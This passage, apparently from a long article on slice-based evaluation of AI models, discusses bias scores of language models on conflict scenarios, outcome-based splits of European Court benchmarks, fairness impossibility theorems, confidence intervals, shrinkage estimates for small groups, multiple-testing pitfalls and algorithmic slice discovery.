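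Any two long answers differ somewhat, so the researchers used fictional countries and real countries without recent conflicts as controls. All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about the controls. The difference was 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B, and the largest gap was 2.11 points, for Qwen3.5-122B.

Average scores also varied between conflicts. They were 5.33 for China and Taiwan and 5.24 for Russia and Ukraine, but 2.89 for Ethiopia and Eritrea. The more famous conflicts may have higher scores because the models' training data includes more about them. The two Qwen models, which are Chinese, were more uneven in scenarios involving China than in their other conflict and tension pairs, by 1.63 and 2.43 points. For the other models, the difference was at most 0.55 points.

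Much of Qwen3.5-122B's unevenness came from rejecting the scenario for only one of the two countries, for example by calling the events factually wrong. It did this in 22.3% of the conflict and tension pairs. Leaving out refusals and rejected scenarios lowered its score on these pairs from 4.96 to 3.27.

A one-sided rejection could reflect political bias or a judgment about plausibility, since Taiwan is much less likely to invade China than the reverse. Abboud and colleagues set the scenarios in the future so that they couldn't contradict real events. Moving them to earlier years made some models less even-handed. Telling the models to accept the scenario as given made both Qwen models and MiniMax-M2.7 more even-handed.

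## What happens when the split is by outcome?

Splitting a benchmark by outcome means, for example, scoring the cases that applicants won separately from those they lost. Unlike an author, date or country, the outcome is often the label that the model has to predict, and nobody knows it until the case is over. FairLex's split into liberal and conservative decisions has only the second problem, because its models predicted a case's subject, not its result.

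### Slices with only one label

If every case in one group ended in a violation, "violation" is the only right answer, so accuracy on that group is recall for violations. Accuracy on the other group, where no case ended in a violation, is recall for "no violation". A program that always answers "violation" scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. The gap comes from always giving the same answer and doesn't show which cases are harder.

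Always answering "violation" gives an accuracy of about 90% on the European Court cases in LexGLUE, a widely used set of legal benchmarks. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) reports that 89.8% of the 1,000 test cases are violations. The training set is similar, with no violation in 914 of its 9,000 cases (10.2%), according to *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026).

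A split by outcome can expose a model that does little more than predict the most common outcome. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 22 recent freedom-of-expression cases, 17 of which ended in a violation. GPT-5.4 got 17 cases right with two of the three prompts and 18 with the other. The 17 right answers could be all 17 violations and none of the other five cases, or 14 violations and three of the others. Only separate scores for violations and non-violations can distinguish these possibilities. Raina and colleagues did observe that the model tended to predict violations.

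Earlier models were much worse at recognising failed claims than successful ones. In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022) trained several versions of BERT-style models on European Court cases. The standard models' best F1 was 75.1 for claims the court upheld and 10.1 for claims it rejected, which was lower than the 11.1 for random guessing.

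The usual labels hide this weakness. If a benchmark lists no violation of an article, the court may have rejected the claim, or the applicant may never have made it. Valvoda and colleagues separated the two. They trained one classifier to predict which articles the applicant would invoke and another to predict which claims would succeed, then combined them:

P(rejected) = P(claimed) × (1 − P(violation | claimed))

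This raised F1 for rejected claims only to 24.0. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the low score. For Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, the data had more rejected claims (1,197) than upheld ones (1,031), yet the standard models identified no rejections correctly. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that courts usually reject a claim by explaining how it differs from earlier successful ones, so rejected claims have less in common with one another.

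### Why the base rate matters

A lawyer with a pending complaint knows the respondent state but not the outcome, so the model's accuracy on "cases that end in a violation" is little help. The lawyer needs to know how often the model's predictions of a given outcome are right, which is precision.

Precision depends on the base rate. Suppose a model recognises 80% of violations and 90% of non-violations in each of two groups of 1,000 cases:

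| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual violations | 500 (50%) | 100 (10%) |
| Violations predicted correctly | 400 | 80 |
| Non-violations predicted correctly | 450 | 810 |
| Non-violations predicted as violations | 50 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| Precision for "violation" | 89% | 47% |

Among cases with the same outcome, the model does equally well on both groups. Its overall accuracy is slightly higher on Group B. But a prediction of "violation" is right 89% of the time in Group A and less than half the time in Group B, because Group B has so many more non-violations that the model can mislabel as violations.

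Clues to the outcome in the case description can also inflate a model's scores, which may be a problem with the French custody judgments. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), a benchmark of UK employment tribunal cases, removes explicit information about the outcome from the model's input. Subtler clues may remain in case descriptions. For example, Raina and colleagues point out that the facts in a European Court judgment are the facts as the court saw them after hearing both sides.

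### Fairness criteria that cannot all hold

The same arithmetic explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared error rates within an outcome and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. The tool's developer compared precision and replied that about the same share of people rated high-risk in each group did reoffend.

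Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings are compatible, using an equation that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of actual negatives that the classifier flags. FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of actual positives that it misses. PPV is precision, and p is the base rate. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their false-positive and false-negative rates can't both match, unless the classifier never flags an actual negative or never catches an actual positive.

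To reach 89% precision in Group B with the same 80% recall, the model in the example above would have to cut its false-positive rate there from 10% to 1.1%. It would then be nine times as likely to misclassify a non-violation in Group A as in Group B.

In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false-negative rates were equal for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Changing the cutoff for "high risk" could not remove the imbalance while keeping precision equal.

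Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% are true positives.
- Balance for the positive class: true positives have the same average score in both groups.
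- Balance for the negative class: true negatives have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. To see why, let y be the average score of true positives and x that of true negatives, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate b, so

b·y + (1 − b)·x = b

The equation can hold at two different values of b only if x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. If y is 0.8 and x is 0.2, it holds at a base rate of 50%. At a base rate of 10%, the average score would be 26%, far above the base rate.

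Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. European Court cases meet neither requirement, since the court finds violations by some states much more often than by others. Any realistic model will therefore show a gap between states on at least one measure. The theorems don't establish which measure matters most.

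### Cases that are missing because of their outcome

Outcomes can also determine which cases enter a benchmark. The European Court examines a complaint in full only if it is admissible, so a collection of full judgments leaves out inadmissible complaints. Collections of appeals leave out cases in which the losing side accepted the ruling, and settled cases may have no ruling.

Suppose the court receives 1,000 complaints, turns away 900, and finds a violation in 90 of the other 100. Violations are then found in 90% of judgments but 9% of complaints. If the model from the earlier example kept its recall of 80% for violations and 90% for non-violations, its precision in predicting violations would be 99% on the judgments and 44% on all complaints. Someone deciding whether to complain needs the 44% figure, which can't be calculated from a benchmark of judgments alone.

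Sometimes an earlier decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome, a problem called selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial. In child welfare, agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the reports they chose to investigate. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) warns that such data can over- or under-represent groups that past decision-makers treated differently.

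Medical researchers have long known a related problem, verification bias, which arises because doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that evaluating a model only on patients with a recorded result can substantially bias estimates of how well it would work in practice.

Collecting more cases through the same process doesn't solve this. The judge may have known something about the defendant that the records leave out. In that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results. A single estimate requires stronger assumptions, mainly that people with the same recorded characteristics had the same outcomes on average whether or not the judge released them.

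Researchers also select cases by outcome on purpose. Saka drew a sample of 100 violations and 100 non-violations from the European Court test set, so that always answering "violation" would score only 50%. On this sample, GPT-5.5 had an AUC of 0.85, barely above the 0.84 of a simple program based on word frequencies. Balancing the sample doesn't distort AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, but it lowers precision. For example, a model with recall of 80% for violations and 90% for non-violations has a precision for violations of 89% on a balanced sample and 99% on the full test set.

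### Why predictions miss the largest awards

When the outcome is a number, evaluators can split cases by its size. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 14,575 European Court judgments in which models predict how much compensation the court awarded for suffering and other intangible harm. The court has no published formula for these awards. The models receive the facts and the violated articles, but not the amount the applicant requested or the court's reasoning about compensation.

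This benchmark also selects cases by outcome. Pu and colleagues started with 18,367 judgments and removed 2,285 because the court had found no violation. They removed another 1,507 for other reasons, mostly because they could not isolate the award. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model predicts compensation in cases the applicant won.

The judgments are split by date, with 10,217 up to July 2019 for training and 2,897 from December 2021 to March 2026 for testing. The most accurate system was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. The next table compares its average error in euros with those of the prompted language model Qwen3.5-9B and an agent using MiniMax-M2.7 that could look up earlier cases and legal guidance.

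| Actual award | Test cases | CatBoost | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniMax agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 953 | 3,089 | 6,597 | 21,977 |
| Up to €10,000 | 1,333 | 2,401 | 3,713 | 6,345 |
| €10,000–50,000 | 493 | 15,486 | 13,404 | 13,121 |
| Over €50,000 | 118 | 125,816 | 113,482 | 102,854 |
| All cases | 2,897 | 9,881 | 10,782 | 16,571 |

CatBoost's average error was €125,816 for awards above €50,000. These cases make up 4% of the test set but account for 52% of CatBoost's total error. The MiniMax agent looks better on large awards, but it also predicted an average of €21,977 for people who received nothing. Its overall error was higher than the €11,006 error of a program that always predicts €3,200, the median training award.

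Even the best possible predictions would be furthest off on extreme outcomes. Suppose a model's inputs are identical for five cases, and the awards are €0, €4,000, €5,000, €6,000 and €60,000. Predicting €5,000 for all five gives the smallest average error, €12,400, but misses the largest award by €55,000. Predicting €60,000 for all five gets that award right but raises the average error to €45,000.

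Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the same effect with supermarket sales. If a product sold nothing, its forecast was almost always too high, because a forecast can't be negative and is almost never exactly zero. If a product sold unusually well, its forecast was mostly too low. This happens even when the forecasts are right on average.

Scoring only extreme outcomes can reward bad forecasts. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes that were partly predictable and partly random. One forecast used all the predictable information correctly, and another exaggerated it by adding 2.5 to the first. Over all outcomes, the correct forecast had an average error of 0.64 and the exaggerated one 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with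 1.35.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead. For the damages benchmark, an evaluator could take all the cases for which CatBoost predicted about €20,000 and check whether the typical award was close to that. A lawyer could also use the result before the ruling, when the forecast is available but the award is not yet known.

Some of CatBoost's errors on large awards are avoidable, though. Pu and colleagues trained it on the logarithm of the award, so predicting €50,000 instead of €100,000 counted about the same as predicting €5,000 instead of €10,000. This penalizes large errors in euros less than training on the award itself would, and a different method might predict large awards better.

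The errors on zero awards have another cause: the models' input did not include the reasons for these awards. In 58% of these cases, the court considered its finding of a violation sufficient compensation, and in 36% the applicant had not claimed money for this kind of harm. A zero award therefore does not mean that the violation was minor. When Pu and colleagues gave an agent using Qwen3.5-Plus the applicants' claims and the court's reasoning, its F1 for recognising zero awards rose from 0.002 to 0.997, and its overall error fell by about half.

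### A constant prediction as a control

The program that always predicts €3,200 is a useful control because it ignores the facts of the case. Any difference in its error between two slices must come from the awards. On cases with no award, it is always wrong by €3,200, so CatBoost's error of €3,089 is only 3% lower. On cases with an award, CatBoost's error is about 11% lower than the control's.

Pu and colleagues also divided the test cases by how closely they resembled earlier ones. They chose 1,000 familiar cases that matched the older judgments in their mix of respondent states, numbers of applicants, types of violation and other features. The remaining 1,897 were less familiar. A third set, of 699 complex cases, contains judgments by the court's Grand Chamber and cases with several applicants and several violations. It overlaps with the other two.

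| Test cases | Error of constant prediction | CatBoost's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | €9,752 | €8,143 | 16.5% |
| Unfamiliar | €11,668 | €10,797 | 7.5% |
| Complex | €22,812 | €20,987 | 8.0% |

CatBoost's error was €2,654 higher on the unfamiliar cases than on the familiar ones. Unfamiliarity doesn't account for the whole difference, because the constant prediction's error was also €1,916 higher on the unfamiliar cases. CatBoost's improvement over the constant prediction is the better comparison, and it was less than half as large on the unfamiliar cases.

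Unfamiliar cases might still be harder to predict from their facts. The constant prediction can't test this because it ignores the facts. Qwen3.5-9B's results are some evidence against it, because Pu and colleagues did not train the model on the older judgments. Its error was about the same as the constant's on familiar cases (€9,777) and 3% lower on unfamiliar ones (€11,312). But the model barely beat the constant, so its errors are a weak test of difficulty.

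The same caution applies to differences between states. CatBoost's average error was €18,585 on cases against Russia and €3,830 on those against Hungary. Pu and colleagues warn that such figures describe the cases in each group, not the effect of the state. More than one applicant was involved in 72.5% of the Russian cases, compared with 56.5% of the Hungarian ones. The largest 5% of awards exceeded about €158,000 for Russia and €25,000 for Hungary. A model that avoids extreme predictions would therefore make larger errors on the Russian cases even if it treated both states alike. Comparing CatBoost with the constant prediction separately for each state would partly correct for this.

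## Could a gap between groups be chance?

A benchmark contains only a sample of the cases a model could face. A model that would get 80% of all similar cases right might get 76 or 85 right in a particular sample of 100. Two groups of cases can therefore have different scores even if the model handles both equally well.

### One planned comparison

Suppose an evaluator decides, before seeing any results, to compare a model's accuracy on two slices. The model gets 80% right on a slice of 100 cases and 88% right on a slice of 900, a gap of 8 points. The standard error (SE) measures how much a score typically varies from one sample of cases to another. For an accuracy p on n independent cases, it is

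SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

This gives 4.0 points for the small slice and 1.1 for the large one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to combine two standard errors when comparing two models, and the same rule works for two slices:

SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(4.0² + 1.1²) ≈ 4.1 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the gap is 8 points, plus or minus about 8. The interval just includes zero, so chance could plausibly explain the gap, but it also includes a true gap of 16 points.

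Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller slice. Adding any number of cases to the larger slice would still leave the margin at almost 8 points, but doubling the smaller slice to 200 cases would reduce it to about 6.

Before collecting data, evaluators can calculate how likely they are to detect a gap of a given size. If the true accuracies were 80% and 88%, slices of 100 and 900 cases would produce a significant result only about half the time. Two slices of equal size would need about 330 cases each to give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A non-significant gap in a small slice is therefore weak evidence that a model performs equally well on both groups.

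The margin of error is smaller when the items come in matched pairs, such as translations of the same question or a scenario with two countries' names swapped. Hard questions tend to be hard in both versions, so comparing within pairs removes some of the variation. If each version's score has a standard error of 4 points and the results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 4 points instead of 5.7. This doesn't help with real court cases against two different states, because they don't come in such pairs.

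### Related items and repeated runs

The formula for the standard error assumes that each case is independent. Rulings on siblings in the French custody data can violate this assumption. If 100 rulings concern 25 families with four children each, and the model always gets all four siblings right or all four wrong, there are only 25 independent results, and the standard error is 8 points instead of 4.

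Most related items are less alike than that. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for how similar the results are within each group of related items:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i and s_j are the scores on two different items from the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum is over all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one (1.34 against 0.44). It was nearly twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, and about 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

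Accounting for clustering, such as several recordings from the same speaker, can change a study's conclusion. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. Black men had the highest error rates, followed by Black women, white men and white women. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that the combination of race and gender had an effect beyond their separate effects. When they first averaged the errors for each speaker, race and gender still mattered, but the evidence for this extra effect disappeared.

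Language models add another source of variation, because they can answer the same question differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this variation. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, averaging two answers cuts the variance of the score by a third and averaging four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

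Retraining can also change the gap, even on the same test cases, because a model trained from a different random starting point comes out slightly different. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs. With a single run, the margin in the example widens from about 8 points to 10. Averaging five runs narrows it to 8.5, but more runs can't take it below 8, because they all use the same test cases. Averaging also doesn't account for other differences in training or scoring, which may be why some gaps reversed between the two FairLex papers.

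### Macro-F1 in small slices

Macro-F1 can vary much more than accuracy, because a few cases with a rare label count for as much as all the others. Suppose a slice has 100 cases, only five of which have the label "violation". The model finds three of the five and wrongly predicts a violation in two other cases:

| Violations found | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 3 of 5 | 96% | 0.79 |
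| 4 of 5 | 97% | 0.86 |

In a slice of 100 cases with only five violations, a single case changes accuracy by one point and macro-F1 by seven or eight. The formula for a proportion's confidence interval doesn't apply to macro-F1, so evaluators usually use the bootstrap. They draw 100 cases from the slice, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval. But the bootstrap can't show how the model would do on violations unlike the five in the slice.

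In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained language models to identify an author's first language from the abstract of a scientific paper. They tested the models on small slices of 50 papers, one for each of eight language groups in each of three periods. Between papers from 2015 or earlier and those from 2023–2025, one model's F1 fell from 0.758 to 0.462 for Japanese authors and from 0.784 to 0.628 for Korean authors.

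F1 isn't a simple proportion, but for a proportion of this size, the change between two sets of 50 papers would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The Japanese drop of 30 points is well outside that margin, but the Korean drop of 16 points is within it. The real margin for Korean is wider, because the early slice had fewer than 50 papers and Utami and Sasano filled it with duplicates, which add no information. The overall drop in accuracy, from 72.8% to 63.3%, is statistically significant. It is more certain than the drops for single languages because it uses all 400 papers in each period.

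### Why the best-minus-worst gap is too large

Many papers report the difference between a model's scores on its best and worst groups. On average, this difference is larger than the true one, because the evaluator picks the two groups after seeing the scores, and chance probably raised the best group's score and lowered the worst group's.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% for every group. The next table shows the gap that chance alone would produce, on average, if an evaluator divided the same 1,000 items into different numbers of groups:

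| Groups | Items in each | Expected best-minus-worst gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2 points |
| 5 | 200 | 7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 12 points |
| 20 | 50 | 21 points |

A model could seem to treat 20 countries much less equally than it treats men and women, only because there are more countries and fewer cases from each.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in six measures of the differences between groups, including the best-minus-worst gap, the ratio of the best score to the worst and the variance between groups. For the variance, they could calculate the bias exactly:

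expected variance of the observed scores = variance of the true scores + average of the groups' squared standard errors

Their correction subtracts the last term. In the example with ten groups, each standard error is 4 points, so the observed scores have an expected variance of 4² = 16 even though the true scores are identical. Subtracting 16 leaves zero. If the observed variance were 36, the corrected variance would be 20, so the standard deviation of the true scores would be about 4.5 points, compared with 6 for the observed scores.

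A confidence interval for the corrected variance needs a further adjustment. The observed scores already contain chance variation, and the bootstrap adds more when it resamples them. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract about twice the original correction from each bootstrap result. In their simulations of 5,000 people in 100 groups with the same true accuracy, 95% intervals with the single correction never contained the true variance of zero. With the double correction, they contained it in 93.0% to 99.7% of simulations, depending on the scenario.

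Another test of the double correction used a model that predicted from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was correct for 87.3% of people overall, but some groups were tiny, and people over 85 made up only 0.1% of the test set. Without the correction, the share of high earners that the model identified seemed to differ significantly by age and race. With the double correction, the intervals for these differences included zero, so the data were consistent with no difference.

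This method corrects the variance, not the best-minus-worst gap. To check the gap, an evaluator can shuffle the group labels among the items and recalculate the gap, thousands of times. If shuffled labels often produce a gap of 12 points, an observed gap of 12 points could easily be due to chance. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) caution in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* that such tests assume the data have the same distribution in every group, which is rarely true of court cases from different states.

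### Sharing information between small groups

Small groups are hard to avoid once evaluators combine attributes. Herlihy and colleagues divided a sample of 5,000 US hospital admissions for diabetes by gender, age and race. Of the 2,689 female patients, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 groups had fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often leave out such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide the people for whom a model works worst.

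An alternative is to move each group's score towards the overall average, by a larger amount when the group is small. One version, called empirical Bayes, uses

estimate = μ + w(Z − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Z is the group's own score, μ is the overall average, σ is the standard error of Z, and τ is the standard deviation of the true scores across groups. Suppose the average accuracy is 80% and τ is 5 points. A group of ten cases with an observed accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so w, the weight on its own score, is only 0.14 and the estimate is 76%. A group of 1,000 cases with an observed accuracy of 70% has a much smaller standard error, so its estimate is 70.6%, close to its own score. *MESD* (2026), which compares how stable the explanations of a model's decisions are across groups, uses the simpler weight n / (n + λ), where the evaluator chooses λ.

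Herlihy and colleagues use regression to share information in a more detailed way. The score of older Hispanic women, for example, can draw on the scores of other women, other older patients and other Hispanic patients. The method starts from a common baseline θ₀ and makes an adjustment θ_j for each gender, age band and race, as well as for each full combination and a few medical factors. It chooses the values that minimise

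Σ (θ₀ + θ·φ_a − Z_a)² / σ_a² + λ Σ |θ_j|

Here φ_a lists the features of group a, and Z_a and σ_a are the group's score and standard error. Dividing by σ_a² gives larger groups more influence, and λ penalises adjustments. Every group keeps its own score if λ is zero, and all groups get the same score if λ is very large. The researchers choose a value in between by testing how well the estimates predict held-back data.

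Herlihy and colleagues had records of 73,988 admissions, so they could compare estimates from samples of 5,000 with the model's real performance on the full set. The regression was much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Empirical Bayes and another standard method did about as well as the regression. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Even so, the sample showed no detectable difference between groups in the rate at which the model missed patients who returned to hospital. They attribute this to the small groups and don't take it as evidence of equal performance.

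Clinical trials have the same problem with small subgroups. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), evidence from pairs of identical large trials suggests that estimates that share information across subgroups can predict subgroup results better than standard estimates do.

These methods do worst when a small group really is different. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) applies one of them to simulated school-test results for student groups in each US state. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students averaged about two per state. For groups this small, heavy borrowing made the intervals more likely to contain the true score, but it made the estimates less accurate when the group differed from the groups it borrowed from. A model that fails badly for a few unusual cases could look almost normal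 after such an adjustment, so an evaluation should also report the raw scores and group sizes.

### Searching through many splits

So far, the evaluator has chosen the groups in advance. If a model treats all groups equally, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a false gap. For 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Tests on overlapping slices are not independent, which usually lowers the figure, but there may be far more than 20 tests. An evaluator who slices by age has to decide where "young" ends, and could try 25, 30, 35 or 40. There are about 35 trillion ways to divide the European Court's 46 states into two groups. The evaluator can also choose accuracy, precision, recall or macro-F1 as the metric. People may make these choices without thinking of them as tests, for instance by looking at a chart of all the states and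 then grouping those with low scores.

Medicine has a famous warning against this. In *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither*, the ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988) reported a trial of treatments for suspected heart attacks, with 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals. Aspirin clearly reduced deaths over the next five weeks. According to SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, an article from a British health-education organisation, the journal's editors or reviewers then asked for results by subgroup. Richard Peto, one of the investigators, objected in principle to searching the data in this way. The investigators eventually agreed, but they first analysed the patients by star sign. CTSU, Oxford University's clinical-trials unit, gives the numbers of deaths:

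| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

(The unit's table has 564 in place of 654, apparently a misprint, since the total is 804.)

Aspirin seemed to have no effect on patients born under Gemini or Libra, or even to harm them slightly, while greatly helping everyone else. Nobody involved believed this, but an ordinary significance test might not have exposed the error. If about equal numbers of patients in each row received aspirin and placebo, the effects in the first two rows differ by about 2.4 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. The result is unsurprising only once we count the 66 ways to choose two star signs out of twelve.

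Splitting a court benchmark after seeing the results carries the same risk, and an explanation is easier to invent. If a model scored badly on cases against two particular states, someone could probably find a legal reason for it, even if the low scores were due to chance.

### When single attributes hide a gap

There is also a strong argument for searching. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of cases brought by men and women against two states, and a model has these accuracies:

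| | State A | State B | Both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Women | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both genders | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model shows no accuracy gap by gender or by state alone, but it is 20 points less accurate for women's cases against State A than for men's. Kearns and colleagues called this problem fairness gerrymandering in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. A developer who checks only single attributes can miss it, or even train a model that passes those checks but still fails on certain combinations of attributes.

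Checking every combination of attributes produces many slices. Four attributes with two values each give 80 slices if an evaluator can fix one or more of them, and each further attribute roughly triples the total. More slices mean more false gaps, and the gaps are also larger because most of these slices have fewer cases.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, describe how Kearns and colleagues took group size into account. Their rule covers the rate of favourable decisions, and requires for every group S that

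|SP(S)| × P(S) ≤ γ

where SP(S) is the difference between the group's rate and everyone else's, P(S) is the group's share of the population, and γ is the largest value allowed. This keeps tiny groups from dominating the result, but it also lets a model treat them very unequally. A 40-point difference for 1% of the population counts the same as a 0.8-point difference for half of it.

Ferrara and colleagues propose a significance test for each group instead. When a group has too few positive or negative decisions for the usual formulas, the test switches to a Bayesian method suited to small samples. They also calculated the smallest group in which a difference could be significant. If a program rejects half of all applicants, it would have to reject at least nine in a group of ten for the difference to be significant. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, it would have to reject every member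 of a group of at least 35, so the test couldn't detect even severe discrimination in a smaller group.

### Letting an algorithm find the slices

Metadata may not include the attribute that matters, so some researchers use an algorithm to search the items themselves for groups on which a model does badly. This is called slice discovery.

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) shows how far such a search can lower a score. Its algorithm looks for a way to split the data into training and test sets so that a model trained on the first fails on the second. After each attempt, it moves test items that the model got right towards the training set, keeps those that the model got wrong in the test set, and trains a new model. It penalises splits that leave too little training data or give the two sets different proportions of labels, since either would make the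 task harder for uninteresting reasons. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 79.4% with a random split and 27.8% with the split that the algorithm found.

The search used the model's errors to choose the test items, so the 27.8% does not estimate the model's accuracy on any natural group. The split can still suggest what to investigate. On a dataset of bird photographs, for example, the algorithm strengthened the existing link between land birds and land backgrounds in the training set, so a model that relied on the background failed on the test set. The algorithm exposed this known flaw in the data without having labels for the backgrounds.

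Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used one set of images to find groups and another to score them. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from a collection of 223,228 images. A clustering algorithm sorted 22,263 validation images into 15 groups, using the model's predictions and visual features from a general-purpose image model. The researchers then assigned 22,281 separate test images to these groups and scored each group. They compared the results with those for 17 groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex, race and the angle of the X-ray.

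Accuracy varied much more across the discovered groups (0.61 to 0.92) than across the recorded ones (0.80 to 0.94). The test images weren't used to find the groups, so luck in choosing the groups can't explain this. After a correction for multiple tests, 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 recorded ones still differed significantly in accuracy from the remaining images. However, these tests treat every image as independent, and the collection includes several X-rays of some patients.

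Base rates are a more serious problem, as Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge. Across the whole test set, the model found only 47% of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared 94% of the other images. It will therefore be less accurate in any group where enlarged hearts are common. If these two rates were the same in every group, the base rates alone would produce most of the range:

| | Discovered groups | Recorded groups |
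|---|---|---|
| Images with an enlarged heart | 8–61% | 10–24% |
| Accuracy expected from the base rate | 0.65–0.90 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |

Bissoto and colleagues reply that base rates can't fully explain the differences, because the share of enlarged hearts that the model found also varied, from 10% to 98%. But the clustering used the model's predictions, which affects that share too. If a group contained only images that the model labelled as enlarged, the model would find 100% of the enlarged hearts in it and classify none of the others correctly, whatever the images showed. The group with the lowest accuracy comes close to this, at 98% and 2%. Its accuracy of 0.61 is about what one would expect for the model's positive predictions, since the overall figures imply that around 58% of them are right.

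Other groups look more informative. In one associated with men with a high body-mass index, the model found only 10% of enlarged hearts, although the margin of error is also 10 points. Bissoto and colleagues used group DRO to retrain the model to do better on another group, which had many patients with pacemakers. Its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers (the average of its accuracy on enlarged and normal hearts) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had a pacemaker label, so an improvement of this size could be chance.

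The groups also depend on which model supplies the visual features. When the researchers used features from a model trained on biomedical images, the range of accuracy was similar, but four of the 15 groups were linked to lung diseases, compared with none before. Several groups in both versions had no clear description. A hospital can still send cases in those groups to a specialist, but it can't tell what went wrong from a label like "group 6".

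### Testing a gap found by searching

The simplest protection against chance gaps is to choose the slices, cut-points and metric, and write them down, before seeing the results. Researchers running clinical trials typically specify about 10 to 30 subgroups in advance. An evaluator can still report anything else they find, along with the number of other splits they tried.

Even planned tests need a correction if there are many of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.25% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. The 8-point gap from the first example would have a margin of error of more than 12 points instead of 8.

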